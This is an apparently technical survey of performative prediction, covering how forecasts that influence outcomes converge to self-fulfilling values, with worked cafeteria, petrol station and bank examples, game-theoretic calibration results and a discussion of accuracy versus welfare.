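The right step depends on how strongly users react. Suppose the response is a straight line, f(A) = c + a(A − c), where c is the self-fulfilling forecast and a is the strength of the influence. If the forecast is too high by e, the outcome differs from c by ae, so the gap between outcome and forecast is (a − 1)e. The error after one step is therefore

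e + s(a − 1)e = (1 − s(1 − a))e.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − s(1 − a). The forecasts converge if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires s(1 − a) to be between 0 and 2. If s = 1/(1 − a), the factor is zero and one step removes the error.

| Example | Influence, a | Steps that converge | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied crowd | −1 | below 1 | 0.5 |
| Less varied crowd | −5 | below 0.33 | 0.17 |
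| Outcome that ignores the forecast | 0 | below 2 | 1 |
| Petrol station | 0.3 | below 2.86 | 1.43 |

A step that suits one crowd can fail badly for another. In the less varied crowd, a half-way step doubles the error each day and reverses its direction. A forecast that starts at 49% moves to 52%, 46%, 58% and then 34%, and eventually alternates between about one third and two thirds, with everyone coming at 1pm one day and nobody the next.

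At the petrol station, the best step is above 1 because drivers' reactions move the true chance towards the forecast. If the assistant publishes 50%, the true chance is 36%, so the gap between them is 14 points, although the forecast is 20 points from 30%. This calculation needs the true chance, or an average over many stations. With a step of 1.43, retraining on a single yes/no outcome could move the forecast below 0% or above 100%.

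If the influence is 1 or more, no positive step works. In the bank example, the influence is about 1.2 near the self-fulfilling forecast of 60%, so each adjustment moves a nearby forecast further from 60%.

Geiger and colleagues also prove a result for users whose preferences drift at random from day to day. If nothing else affects the outcome, a step of 1/(1 − a) makes each day's forecast equal to the expected outcome. If one-off events such as a cancelled lecture also affect it, the best step is 1/(1 − a) multiplied by the share of the forecast error's variance that comes from uncertainty about lasting preferences. If that share is one half, the best step for the varied crowd falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

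A smaller step reduces noise in the forecast but corrects errors more slowly. Suppose preferences are stable and one-off events change the share at 1pm by about 6 percentage points a day. With a step of 0.5, the forecast fluctuates around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A step of 0.1 reduces this to 1 point, but the assistant needs about ten days to remove 90% of an initial error.

### Learning the step size

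As a first approximation, Geiger and colleagues suggest fitting the formula to past records, as if users did not react to forecasts. This can give the wrong step. Suppose that before the assistant existed, preferences drifted slowly and one-off events hardly mattered. Yesterday's share would then be the best forecast of today's, so the fitted step would be 1, and a step of 1 makes the varied crowd oscillate. Records from before the launch contain no reactions to forecasts, so they cannot be used to estimate how strongly forecasts influence users. Geiger and colleagues accept that in principle the assistant has to learn the step from how users respond, as it would learn a control policy.

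Another option is to measure the influence and calculate the step from it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two rounds of retraining are enough when the response is linear. In the varied crowd, the naive assistant's first three forecasts are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3. The first change is 0.4 and the second is −0.4, and their ratio is the influence, −1. The self-fulfilling forecast follows directly:

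(0.7 − (−1) × 0.3) / (1 − (−1)) = 0.5.

The designer can therefore skip the remaining rounds, even if retraining would never have converged.

The calculation assumes that the assistant observes expected outcomes and that nothing else changes. Suppose a new timetable adds 10 percentage points to the share at 1pm from the second day. The third forecast is 0.4 instead of 0.3, so the designer would estimate an influence of −0.75 and a self-fulfilling forecast of 0.53, when the true values are −1 and 0.55. Publishing different forecasts on randomly chosen days, as in the petrol example, takes longer but is more reliable.

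### Repeated risk minimisation

Many assistants use a model with thousands or millions of parameters instead of adjusting one number. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse what happens when developers keep retraining such a model. Their procedure, *repeated risk minimisation*, has three steps:

1. Publish the current model's forecasts and collect the outcomes.
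2. Fit a new model that has the lowest average loss on those outcomes.
3. Replace the old model with the new one and start again.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes its forecasts cause gives the same model back. If the score is strictly proper and the model can represent any forecast, a stable model's forecasts are self-fulfilling. Let f(p) be the distribution of outcomes when forecast p is published. Retraining fits outcomes that are already fixed, so their entropy is constant and the best fit is f(p). Retraining therefore leaves the forecast unchanged only when f(p) = p. The forecast with the best expected score is usually different, because that score also depends on how publishing the forecast changes the entropy.

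A less flexible model can be stable without being accurate. In the earlier example of a petrol station with quiet and busy days, a model that can publish only one number settles at 30%, even though that forecast is wrong by 20 points every day.

#### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three quantities:

- **Strong convexity, γ.** The slope of the loss increases by at least γ for each unit that the parameters change.
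- **Smoothness, β.** That slope changes by at most β for each unit that the parameters or the data change.
- **Sensitivity, ε.** Changing the parameters by one unit moves the outcome distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. For a yes/no forecast under the Brier score, the slope of the loss is 2(p − y), so γ and β are both 2 and the condition becomes an influence below 1. The petrol station meets this condition, and retraining there multiplies the error by 0.3 each round. The varied crowd narrowly fails to meet it, which is why its forecasts alternate.

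When any of the assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. A loss that is convex but not strongly convex does not guarantee convergence, although it is often enough in ordinary machine learning. For flexible forecasts, however, the choice of strictly proper score does not matter. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that exact retraining with any such score replaces p with f(p), so it converges whenever the influence is below 1 everywhere.

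With several time slots, a forecast for one slot can also affect the others. Suppose each extra person in the noon forecast moves 0.6 people from noon to 1pm, and each extra person in the 1pm forecast moves 0.6 people the other way. Although each effect is below 1, the two add up if the noon forecast is 10 people too high and the 1pm forecast is 10 too low. The next errors are then 12 people in the opposite directions, and the errors grow by 20% a day. Hardt shows that, for linear responses, retraining converges from every starting point exactly when every eigenvalue of the table of influences has a size below 1. The errors grow in this example because one eigenvalue is −1.2.

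*Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that, in practice, developers stop retraining when the model's parameters hardly change. This is a sound test when the model publishes a single number and the developer refits it fully, because the change from p to f(p) equals the forecast's error. With damping, the change is only the step size s times the error. An assistant retrained daily with a step size of 0.01 could change its forecast by a tenth of a point a day while the forecast is 10 points too high.

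Conditional forecasts can make repeated retraining unnecessary. If conditioning removes the forecast's influence, as Boeken and colleagues require, the parameters no longer change after the first fit.

### Gradient descent, regret and prediction markets

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model a little after each outcome instead of refitting it. For a single probability under the Brier score, one update with learning rate η is

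new p = p + 2η(y − p),

which is Expodamp with a step of 2η. A low learning rate therefore damps oscillations without anyone designing it to. Under the logarithmic score, the update is larger near certainty because the curve bends more sharply there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is 0.4 at a forecast of 50% and about 1.1 at 90%, which is too large for the varied crowd.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a self-fulfilling forecast if it starts near that forecast and the influence there is below γ/β. For yes/no outcomes, this again means an influence between −1 and 1. The condition is stricter than necessary when users avoid what the assistant forecasts. The less varied crowd has an influence of −5, but gradient descent still converges with steps below one third. The proof covers updates on expected outcomes. If each update uses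 a single outcome, the forecast keeps fluctuating unless the steps shrink over time.

#### Measuring regret

In online learning, *regret* is the difference between a forecaster's total loss and a benchmark's. Oesterheld and colleagues' benchmark is an imaginary forecaster who sees the published forecast, knows the chance it produces, and is scored on the same outcomes. At the petrol station, publishing 15% leads to a shortage 25.5% of the time. The benchmark would forecast 25.5% and have an expected Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.201 for the assistant. The assistant's regret therefore grows by 0.011 a day, even though the self-fulfilling forecast would have a higher loss.

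The expected regret from each forecast is that forecast's divergence from the outcome distribution. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the score is strictly proper, the response is continuous and the losses do not vary too wildly, then the average regret goes to zero exactly when the average error does. The forecasts do not have to converge. In the bank example, an assistant could keep switching between 10% and 90% and have no regret.

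Regret against the best fixed forecast is a much weaker standard. In the two-user game, the best fixed forecast gives noon a two-thirds chance. The running average is wrong every day, yet it eventually does about as well as that forecast.

This distinction limits a result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). The paper treats retraining as follow-the-leader, an algorithm that picks the model that would have done best on the data so far. If the designer chooses at random among the models from all rounds, the mixture is performatively stable on average, up to an error that shrinks as data accumulate. The proof makes no assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, so it covers cases where no single model is stable.

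However, a stable mixture can still mislead users. In the crowd of identical users, who all choose the same slot, retraining produces forecasts close to 50%. On average, half the users come at 1pm, but on any particular day either all of them do or none do.

#### Many small forecasters

A prediction market can reduce the incentive to steer by dividing influence over the published forecast among many traders. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a forecast, the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital, and a proper score determines each trader's reward. They prove that in equilibrium, the upper bound on a trader's error is proportional to that trader's weight.

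In the petrol station example, a single forecaster who accounts for the forecast's influence publishes 15%. If ten equal traders each account for their influence, the market forecast is 29.1%. With a hundred, it is 29.9%, close to the self-fulfilling 30%. The model assumes that traders already know the response function, and it does not show that an equilibrium exists. If one trader holds most of the capital, the market forecast can be badly wrong even when the small traders are accurate.

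### Old data and strong influence

Developers often keep data from earlier rounds when they retrain, and this can have the same effect as damping. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that reusing this data can make retraining converge for a wider class of problems, and can make it converge faster than the best rate standard retraining can guarantee. They also observed faster convergence on several benchmarks.

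The varied crowd illustrates the benefit. Suppose the assistant publishes the average of the last two days' outcomes. After forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7, its next forecasts are 0.5, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.525, and they keep converging towards 0.5. The first two forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, so the outcomes that followed them partly cancel when averaged.

If the influence is positive and above 1, damping and averaging do not help. Hardt fixes this by adding a penalty for large predictions, δ times the squared prediction, to the squared error. Retraining then converges if and only if the size of the influence is below 1 + δ.

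But the penalty changes what retraining converges to. Hardt gives the example of a video platform that displays a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time. Suppose two videos would have watch times of 2 and 4 minutes on quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes to the actual watch time. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With δ = 1, they settle at 4 and 8 minutes, while the actual watch times are 8 and 16. The predictions have the right ranking and the right ratio, but each is half the actual watch time.

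That may be good enough for recommending videos, but not for publishing forecasts. In the varied crowd, the same penalty makes the forecast settle at one third when the actual share is two thirds. A designer who knows how strongly the forecast influences the outcome can multiply this forecast by 1.5 to get the self-fulfilling one. Expodamp needs no such correction because it stops moving only when the forecast equals the outcome.

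Retraining is also harder when several forecasters influence one another's data. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) gives a condition for finite samples. The forecasters' combined sensitivity, which is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities, must be less than half of a number that measures how sharply their losses curve. If that number is 1, four forecasters that each have a sensitivity of 0.2 meet the condition, since their combined sensitivity is 0.4, but seven do not.

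### Exploring when there are only a few users

Damping does not solve the two-user game, because each user switches abruptly between noon and 1pm. For small groups whose individual choices the assistant can observe, Geiger and colleagues propose a second algorithm, *Partpred*. It starts with a finite list of candidate forecasts that contains every outcome distribution the users could produce without randomising.

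1. Publish one candidate for r days and record the users' choices.
2. Find the candidate closest to the record. If it is the published one, keep publishing it forever.
3. Otherwise, pick at random one user whose behaviour differed from the forecast. Correct the forecast for that user only, and test the new forecast.
4. If the assistant has already tested that forecast, pick an untested one at random.
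5. After testing the whole list, settle on the candidate that was closest to its own record.

Suppose the assistant forecasts noon for both users and both go at 1pm. The naive assistant would change both forecasts. Partpred changes only one, for example user 1's to 1pm. User 1 still expects user 2 at noon and goes at 1pm. User 2 now expects user 1 at 1pm and goes at noon, so both forecasts are right.

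Geiger and colleagues prove that if the game has a strict equilibrium and each day's circumstances are independent of earlier days, Partpred finds a self-fulfilling forecast with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer has to make r large enough and wait long enough. The proof bounds the chance of the two possible mistakes, settling on a wrong forecast and failing to recognise a right one. Both become unlikely as r grows, because the recorded frequencies approach the true probabilities.

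A modified version of the retraining procedure reaches an equilibrium without random search in a *congestion game*, where a user's payoff from a slot depends only on how many others choose it. This result requires that users have no private information and that all the equilibria are strict. The assistant may correct several users at once, provided that no two of them leave the same slot or move to the same slot. The proof uses a number called the *potential*, which rises by exactly as much as a user gains from switching slots. In the two-user game, the potential is 2 when both go at noon, 1 when both go at 1pm and 3 when they split. Every correction raises the potential, so the assistant never returns to an earlier forecast and must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

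Partpred can be very slow when users have private information. Suppose user 2's meeting overruns one day in four, so user 2 goes at noon 75% of the time in equilibrium. The list then has eight candidates, and the assistant has to distinguish 75% from 100%. With r = 20, it would mistake 75% for 100% about 9% of the time. With r = 100, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, but testing the whole list could take 800 days. Even without private information, ten users with two slots each have 1,024 combinations of choices. Geiger and colleagues present Partpred as a proof of concept and assume that the designer already has the list.

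### The cafeteria experiment

Geiger and colleagues tested only Expodamp with real users, through the campus cafeteria's web app. The app published a new queue forecast each morning, and between 15 and 45 of the roughly 400 daily customers used it. The assistant used Expodamp, with a step fitted to earlier records, for 35 days and a running average of all earlier outcomes for another 35.

| Method | Mean squared error |
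|---|---|
| Expodamp | 69.56 |
| Running average | 74.25 |

Expodamp's total squared error was about 6% lower than the running average's. According to the paper's formula, this total adds up the squared errors at all 18 time points in each forecast, so a typical error at one point was about 1.97 for Expodamp and 2.03 for the running average. These errors are measured in units of a proxy for the number of people in the queue.

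Geiger and colleagues report no uncertainty for this difference, and it could easily be due to chance. Even if the errors at the 18 points were independent, equally large on average and normally distributed, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 24. The standard error of the difference between two 35-day averages would then be about 5.7, more than the observed difference of 4.69. Real queue errors probably vary together, since a busy day affects many of the 18 points, which would make the standard error larger.

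The two methods also ran one after the other, so a change in the menu, the weather or the exam timetable could have favoured one of them. Assigning the methods to weeks at random would have reduced this problem.

Even a real advantage would not show that Expodamp dampened users' reactions. A running average is Expodamp with a step of 1/t on day t. If preferences in the varied crowd are stable, it also converges to 50%. However, it adapts slowly later on. If the self-fulfilling forecast changes after 35 days, the running average needs 15 more days to correct half of its error, while Expodamp with a step of 0.5 needs one. Expodamp could therefore do better just by following changes in demand, even if nobody reacted to the forecasts. Few customers used the app, so their direct influence on the queue was limited anyway.

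Geiger and colleagues did not measure waiting times or satisfaction, so the experiment does not show whether users were better off. A long but predictable queue could also produce a lower squared error. They claim only that the results give "empirical hints" that the algorithm works.

A stronger experiment would also estimate how far the forecasts are from a self-fulfilling one. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for estimating a stable model and its uncertainty under repeated risk minimisation. But if daily errors vary as much as the rough calculation suggests, a single cafeteria would need about 400 days with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.69. A trial in many cafeterias at once would be more practical.

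## One public forecast or a separate forecaster for each user

Each user could also have their own forecaster. In the two-user cafeteria game, user 1's model would predict when user 2 will come, and user 2's model would predict when user 1 will come. Neither user would see the other's forecast, and both models would learn from a record of how the two users acted on their forecasts.

A forecast that only user 1 sees can't affect what user 2 does that day. It is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, so a plain proper score for that day rewards an honest forecast. Over longer periods, the forecast does influence user 2, because user 1 acts on it and user 2's model learns from those actions.

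### Calibration and correlated equilibrium

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, analysed players who meet repeatedly, forecast each other's choices and play a best response to the forecast. They require only that the forecasts be calibrated in the long run. To define this exactly, let N(p) be the number of days, out of T, on which user 1's model gives user 2 probability p of going at noon, and let r(p) be the share of those days on which user 2 does so. The model is calibrated if the sum over all forecasts p of

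|r(p) − p| × N(p)/T

shrinks to zero as T grows.

Under these conditions, the long-run frequencies of the players' joint choices approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. Suppose an umpire draws a pair of choices from a distribution that both players know, and tells each player only their own choice. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by choosing differently while the other follows the umpire. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the umpire draws the two choices independently.

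Taking turns is a correlated equilibrium of the cafeteria game. The umpire tosses a coin and sends one user at noon and the other at 1pm. The user at noon gets 2 and the user at 1pm gets 1, so each averages 1.5. Either would get 0 by switching. In the Nash equilibrium where both users independently go at noon with probability 2/3, they meet on five days out of nine and average only 2/3. Odd and even dates would work as well as an umpire if both models had learned the pattern.

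### Why calibrated forecasts lead there

The proof looks at each user's choices separately. For user 1 and noon, it goes as follows.

1. Pick out the days on which user 1 went at noon. On each of them, user 1's model gave user 2 at most a 2/3 chance of going at noon, because above 2/3 user 1 prefers 1pm.
2. The average of those forecasts is therefore also at most 2/3. In general, if an action is a best response to several forecasts, it is also a best response to their average.
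3. Because the model is calibrated, the share of those days on which user 2 went at noon approaches the average forecast.
4. User 1 therefore could not have gained by going at 1pm on all those days instead.

The same reasoning applies to the days when user 1 went at 1pm, and to user 2. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium, except that each user's own choice replaces the umpire's message.

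Step 3 can fail if a user responds to the same forecast in different ways. Suppose both models forecast 2/3 every day, which leaves both users indifferent, and both users go at noon two days out of every three and at 1pm on the third. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the users meet every day and get 0. Foster and Vohra give a similar example and assume that users always break ties the same way.

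The running average in the previous section only seemed calibrated. Both users went at noon when its forecast was slightly below 2/3 and at 1pm when it was slightly above. A calibration plot with ten bins hides this error because it puts all these forecasts in one bin. Foster and Vohra's definition treats each forecast separately, so it reveals the error.

### Calibration leaves many equilibria possible

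Foster and Vohra also prove that in almost every game, calibrated forecasts can lead to any correlated equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are poor. In the following example, the two users repeat a four-day cycle and choose noon when they are indifferent.

| Day | User 1's forecast of noon for user 2 | User 1 goes at | User 2's forecast of noon for user 1 | User 2 goes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
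| 1 | 2/3 | noon | 2/3 | noon |
| 2 | 2/3 | noon | 2/3 | noon |
| 3 | 2/3 | noon | 100% | 1pm |
| 4 | 100% | 1pm | 2/3 | noon |

Both models are calibrated. For example, user 1's model forecasts a 2/3 chance that user 2 will go at noon on each of the first three days, and user 2 does so on two of them. But the users meet on half the days and average a payoff of 0.75, half of what they would get by taking turns.

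A proper score measures more than calibration. User 1's model has an average Brier loss of 2/9 over the first three days, and it could reduce this to zero by learning the cycle. User 1 would then go at 1pm on days 1 and 2, which would end the cycle.

Some other correlated equilibria are better for both users than any Nash equilibrium. Suppose there are three slots. User 1 gets 1 point for coming in the same slot as user 2, and user 2 gets 1 point for coming one slot after user 1, where the first slot counts as following the last. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and average 1/3. Foster and Vohra describe a correlated equilibrium that uses only the six combinations in which exactly one user succeeds, and each user averages 1/2. If both users instead rely on running averages, they cycle through the same six combinations but stay longer and longer in each, and their play never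 gets close to a correlated equilibrium.

Calibration is also hard to guarantee when the forecasts are predictable. If user 2 knew the forecast and did the opposite, going at noon whenever it was below 50% and at 1pm otherwise, no fixed rule would stay calibrated. Foster and Vohra show that a model can stay calibrated against any behaviour by randomising its forecasts. Each user can do this alone, but with more than two users, each user's model has to forecast the joint choices of all the others. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell reach the same set of equilibria without forecasts by having players adjust their choices at random according to how much they regret them.

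### What changes when everyone sees the same forecast

*Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) replaces the separate forecasts with one public forecast of everyone's choices. Play then approaches a mixture of approximate Nash equilibria. The set of such mixtures is usually much smaller than the set of correlated equilibria. It includes taking turns, since the users play a Nash equilibrium every day, but not the four-day cycle.

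The cycle depends on the users having different information. On day 4, user 1 knows that user 2 will come at noon, while user 2 is unsure about user 1. With a public forecast, both have the same information, and any remaining randomness in their choices is independent. If the assistant uses a forecast often, calibration requires that forecast to match the choices users make in response to it. Those choices are independent and close to best responses to an accurate forecast, so they form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

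Kakade and Foster's forecaster is deterministic, and each user privately rounds the forecast up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. This lets the assistant bring about the equilibrium in which both users randomise, which it could not do when indifferent users all broke ties the same way. Suppose it publishes 66.3% for both users and they round to whole percentages. Each user rounds down to 66% with a probability of about 66.3% and goes at noon, or rounds up to 67% and goes at 1pm, so the forecast is self-fulfilling.

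The method needs only the history of play, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of players and actions. A smaller set of equilibria can also be a disadvantage. In the three-slot game, a public forecast leads to the Nash equilibrium, where each player gets 1/3, while separate calibrated forecasts could lead to 1/2 each.

Each user could run the same algorithm on the same record, so nobody has to publish the forecast. Separate assistants from one supplier, trained on the same data, might therefore behave much like one public assistant.

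### Cross-Validation Equilibrium

Calibration is a long-run property, but a single user's model may have little data. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (Spiegler and Waizmann, 2026) analyses what happens when each player's model learns from a noisy sample of the behaviour that the models produce.

For each situation, such as a quiet or a busy day, the sample contains the average outcome plus a random error. The training program can estimate each situation's average separately or pool the situations into one estimate, and it picks whichever has the lower expected squared error on new data. The player best-responds to that estimate. In a *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, the resulting behaviour has the same averages as the behaviour that produced the samples.

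Suppose the two situations are equally likely, with true averages x₁ and x₂ and sampling errors e₁ and e₂. Leaving out the noise in the new data, which affects both options equally, the squared errors are

- separate estimates: (e₁² + e₂²)/2;
- one pooled estimate: ((e₁ + e₂)/2)² + ((x₂ − x₁)/2)².

Separate estimates are better exactly when |e₁ − e₂| is smaller than |x₂ − x₁|. Pooling ignores a real difference but averages out some of the noise. Spiegler and Waizmann assume that the program can average over many validation samples, so it always finds the better option.

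#### The team-effort game

Two cooks, for example, choose how hard to work. If their efforts are a and b, the payoff of the cook who chooses a is

δθ(a + b) + (1 − δ)ab − a²/2.

Here θ is the value of effort that day, which both cooks know, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. When δ is small, effort pays off mainly if the other cook also works hard. Each cook's best response is δθ plus (1 − δ) times the effort forecast for the other cook. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose an effort of θ.

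Let λ be the probability that a model estimates quiet and busy days separately. The difference between the cooks' average efforts on the two kinds of day is then

δ(θ₂ − θ₁) / (1 − λ(1 − δ)),

and λ is the probability that |e₁ − e₂| is below this difference. For some values, several λ satisfy both conditions. The table shows the solutions when θ is 10 on quiet days and 20 on busy days, δ is 0.1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.36.

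| | Models with separate estimates | Average effort on quiet days | Average effort on busy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low response | 33% | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| Medium response | 92% | 12.1 | 17.9 |
| High response | 99.6% | 10.2 | 19.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | – | 10 | 20 |

In the low-response equilibrium, each cook's model usually predicts the same effort from the other cook every day, so each cook's effort barely changes from day to day. The true difference of 1.4 is then hard to detect in noisy data, and pooling usually gives the better forecast. Each cook's expected payoff is about 135, compared with about 147 in the high-response equilibrium and 150 in the Nash equilibrium.

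In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, players' beliefs about one another are correct given what they know. Here, a pooled model underestimates the other cook's effort on busy days, even though the training program selected it for accuracy on new data. If the models are allowed to treat every situation separately, beliefs become correct and play approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears. But for any fixed amount of noise, a small enough δ keeps the cooks' efforts nearly the same every day.

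More data can remove the bad equilibria. If each model had a hundred times as many observations, the errors would be a tenth as large, and only an equilibrium very close to Nash would remain. This favours a shared record over one that each user compiles alone.

The effect is different when each player wants to do less as others do more, as with companies that produce the same good. There is only one symmetric equilibrium, but output varies more than in the Nash equilibrium. A company with a pooled model underestimates how strongly its rival reacts to high demand, and so reacts too strongly itself. Asymmetric equilibria can also exist. In one example, one company's model separates the situations 47% of the time and the other's 94%.

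A more detailed model does not always help its user either. In a zero-sum betting game with very noisy data, a player whose model always separates different situations loses an average of an eighth of the stake per round to a player whose model can pool them.

### AI agents that infer one another's strategies

An AI agent could also try to work out the other player's *strategy* for the repeated game, meaning the rule that turns past play into the next choice, such as "take turns". Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which such agents approach a Nash equilibrium without special training. The game repeats forever, and everyone observes all choices. There are four main assumptions:

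- **Bayesian updating.** Each agent starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule.
- **A grain of truth.** These beliefs never give zero probability to something that can actually happen.
- **Near-best responses.** From some point on, each agent's plan is almost optimal given its beliefs.
- **A suitable game.** Kang excludes games in which every player would do worse by committing to one action, and letting the others best-respond, than the others could force on them anyway. This rules out rock-paper-scissors but allows the cafeteria game, where a user who commits to noon gets 2 and the other can hold a user to no less than 2/3.

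Kang proves that for any tolerance ε, there is almost surely a day after which expected future play stays within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The grain of truth ensures that the agents' forecasts become accurate for the path play actually takes. As with a public forecast, near-best responses to accurate forecasts are close to an equilibrium. The agents may still be wrong about what would follow choices that nobody makes.

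Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so Kang assumes that an agent draws one hypothesis about the other's strategy from its beliefs and best-responds to that, rather than best-responding exactly. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. If the agent gives "always noon" a 90% chance and "take turns" 10%, this limit is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The limit falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

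This version assumes that the agent has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the other agent's true strategy, which is a demanding condition. If the other agent is also learning, its true strategy includes how it learns. Kang cites evidence that language models learn from context in a roughly Bayesian way, but that evidence comes from stable environments.

The theorem also concerns equilibria of the whole repeated game, including ones in which companies can keep prices high by threatening to punish any price cut. Under similar assumptions, agents that predict only the next choice can instead reach an equilibrium of the one-day game.

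Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games, from the prisoner's dilemma to competing marketing promotions. One version of the agent had no added procedure, a second predicted the next move and responded to it, and a third inferred a strategy and planned ahead. Kang reports that, as in the theory, predicting the next move was often enough for a one-day equilibrium, but sustaining equilibria that depend on future rewards required planning.

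The experiments made it fairly easy to infer the other agent's strategy, because the planning agent chose from a short list designed so that play would rule out wrong answers. The planning agent then compared a fixed set of plans by simulation. Each agent also played against a copy of itself. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether assistants from different developers would coordinate.

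### Predicting oneself as well as others

Users may also be wrong about their own future behaviour. *On Multiagent Online Problems with Predictions* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan, 2026) gives each agent two predictors, one for itself and one for the others. In its example, the members of a group need some equipment, but none of them knows for how long. Each member can rent it for $1 a day, or the group can buy a permanent licence if the members pledge enough money between them.

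Istrate and colleagues compare each agent's cost with the lowest cost possible in hindsight. An agent can achieve that lowest cost if its predictors of its own behaviour and of the others' behaviour are both perfect. A perfect self-predictor alone doesn't improve the worst case, and a perfect predictor of the others doesn't protect an agent that blindly trusts a wrong prediction about itself. Suppose the licence costs $100, renting costs $1 a day, and the others will pledge nothing. An agent that expects to stay three days rents. If it stays 1,000 days and never revises its plan, it pays $1,000 instead of $100.

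Their remedy is an algorithm with an adjustable level of trust in each predictor. In simulations with a licence price of 100, it performed acceptably when the self-predictions contained random errors. But the other agents' pledges were random and did not respond to the agent, so the simulations did not test what happens when everyone uses such predictors. The framework concerns individual decisions and does not establish that the agents reach an equilibrium.

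### What favours each design

For a large crowd, a public assistant needs less data because the totals for each slot are enough. A personal model that learns only from its user's own visits has a small sample, which can lead to poor Cross-Validation Equilibria. Personal models could all use the cafeteria's published totals, but they would then repeat work that a central assistant could do once. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about users who do their own forecasting.

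In small groups, both designs may need records of individual choices. A personal model, however, can use its owner's calendar or plans without sending them to anyone. It can also use its owner's private knowledge about other people, such as what user 1 sees of user 2's morning meeting. A public forecast cannot include that knowledge unless user 1 shares it.

A public forecast also gives its operator power over which equilibrium the users reach. The operator could give user 1 the better slot, noon, every day. The forecast would always be correct, so no measure of accuracy would reveal the favouritism. With personal models, no operator has this power unless one company supplies most of them.

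But users can steer one another's models. If user 1 goes at noon every day regardless of the forecast, user 2's model will learn to predict this and user 2 will switch to 1pm. This also works on a public assistant that learns from a small group. In a crowd of 400, one person has almost no effect on the forecasts under either design.

For a cafeteria, a public forecast of the totals seems better, with each user's own device adding what only that user knows. Separate forecasters make more sense for a few parties with secrets to protect, such as competing companies, which might not trust a common forecaster to choose between equilibria.

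## Judging whether the equilibrium reached is a good one

If a forecast is self-fulfilling and users meet the four assumptions of the first theorem, no user can gain by switching alone. But even when the accuracy loss is zero, users might all gain if several of them switched together, or if the assistant had published a different self-fulfilling forecast.

### The case for accuracy as a proxy

Geiger and colleagues give several reasons for training the assistant on accuracy rather than on *social welfare*, a measure that combines all users' payoffs, for example by adding them up.

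The assistant can measure its accuracy, but records of behaviour reveal only part of users' welfare. A user who eats at 1pm may like that time or may be avoiding the noon queue. Queue records can at least be used to estimate the time users spend waiting. Suppose the cafeteria counts the queue every ten minutes, 18 times a day, and finds 25 people on average. Customers then spend about 25 × 180 = 4,500 minutes a day in the queue, or about 11 minutes each if there are 400 of them. These records don't measure the inconvenience of eating at a bad time, and a cafeteria that minimised waiting alone would spread lunch from early morning to late evening.

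Another reason to favour accuracy is that users can easily interpret an accurate forecast and check it against the queue they find. Once the assistant has converged, following it is also in each user's own interest. An assistant that maximised total welfare would sometimes have to send a user to a worse slot for the benefit of others, and a user who noticed would have a reason to ignore it. This seems the best argument for accuracy, because a plan designed to maximise welfare does not achieve that if people abandon it.

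Geiger and colleagues also note that welfare measures are hard to choose and to impose on people, and they think equilibria in coordination problems can be quite efficient. The two-user cafeteria game supports the second point, since both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 3, the highest possible. But they concede that equilibria can be much worse than the best outcome. If several forecasts are self-fulfilling and the designer declines to choose a welfare measure, the training method and the starting point determine which forecast results.

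### Three accurate forecasts for one bank

The bank example by Oesterheld and colleagues has the response function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table applies it to six forecasts, and its numbers are calculations, not data about real banks.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Error in percentage points | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 5.2 | 0.078 |
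| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 5.4 | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 0.054 |

Training an assistant on distance doesn't favor any of the three accurate forecasts over the others, but the choice matters a great deal to savers. Suppose moving 100 euros to another bank costs 10 euros, and a saver who stays loses 50 euros in a run. At a 10% risk, staying costs 5 euros on average, so the saver stays. At a 90% risk, staying would cost 45 euros on average, so the saver pays 10 euros to move the money. Both decisions are best responses to accurate forecasts, but the saver's average loss is twice as large in the second case.

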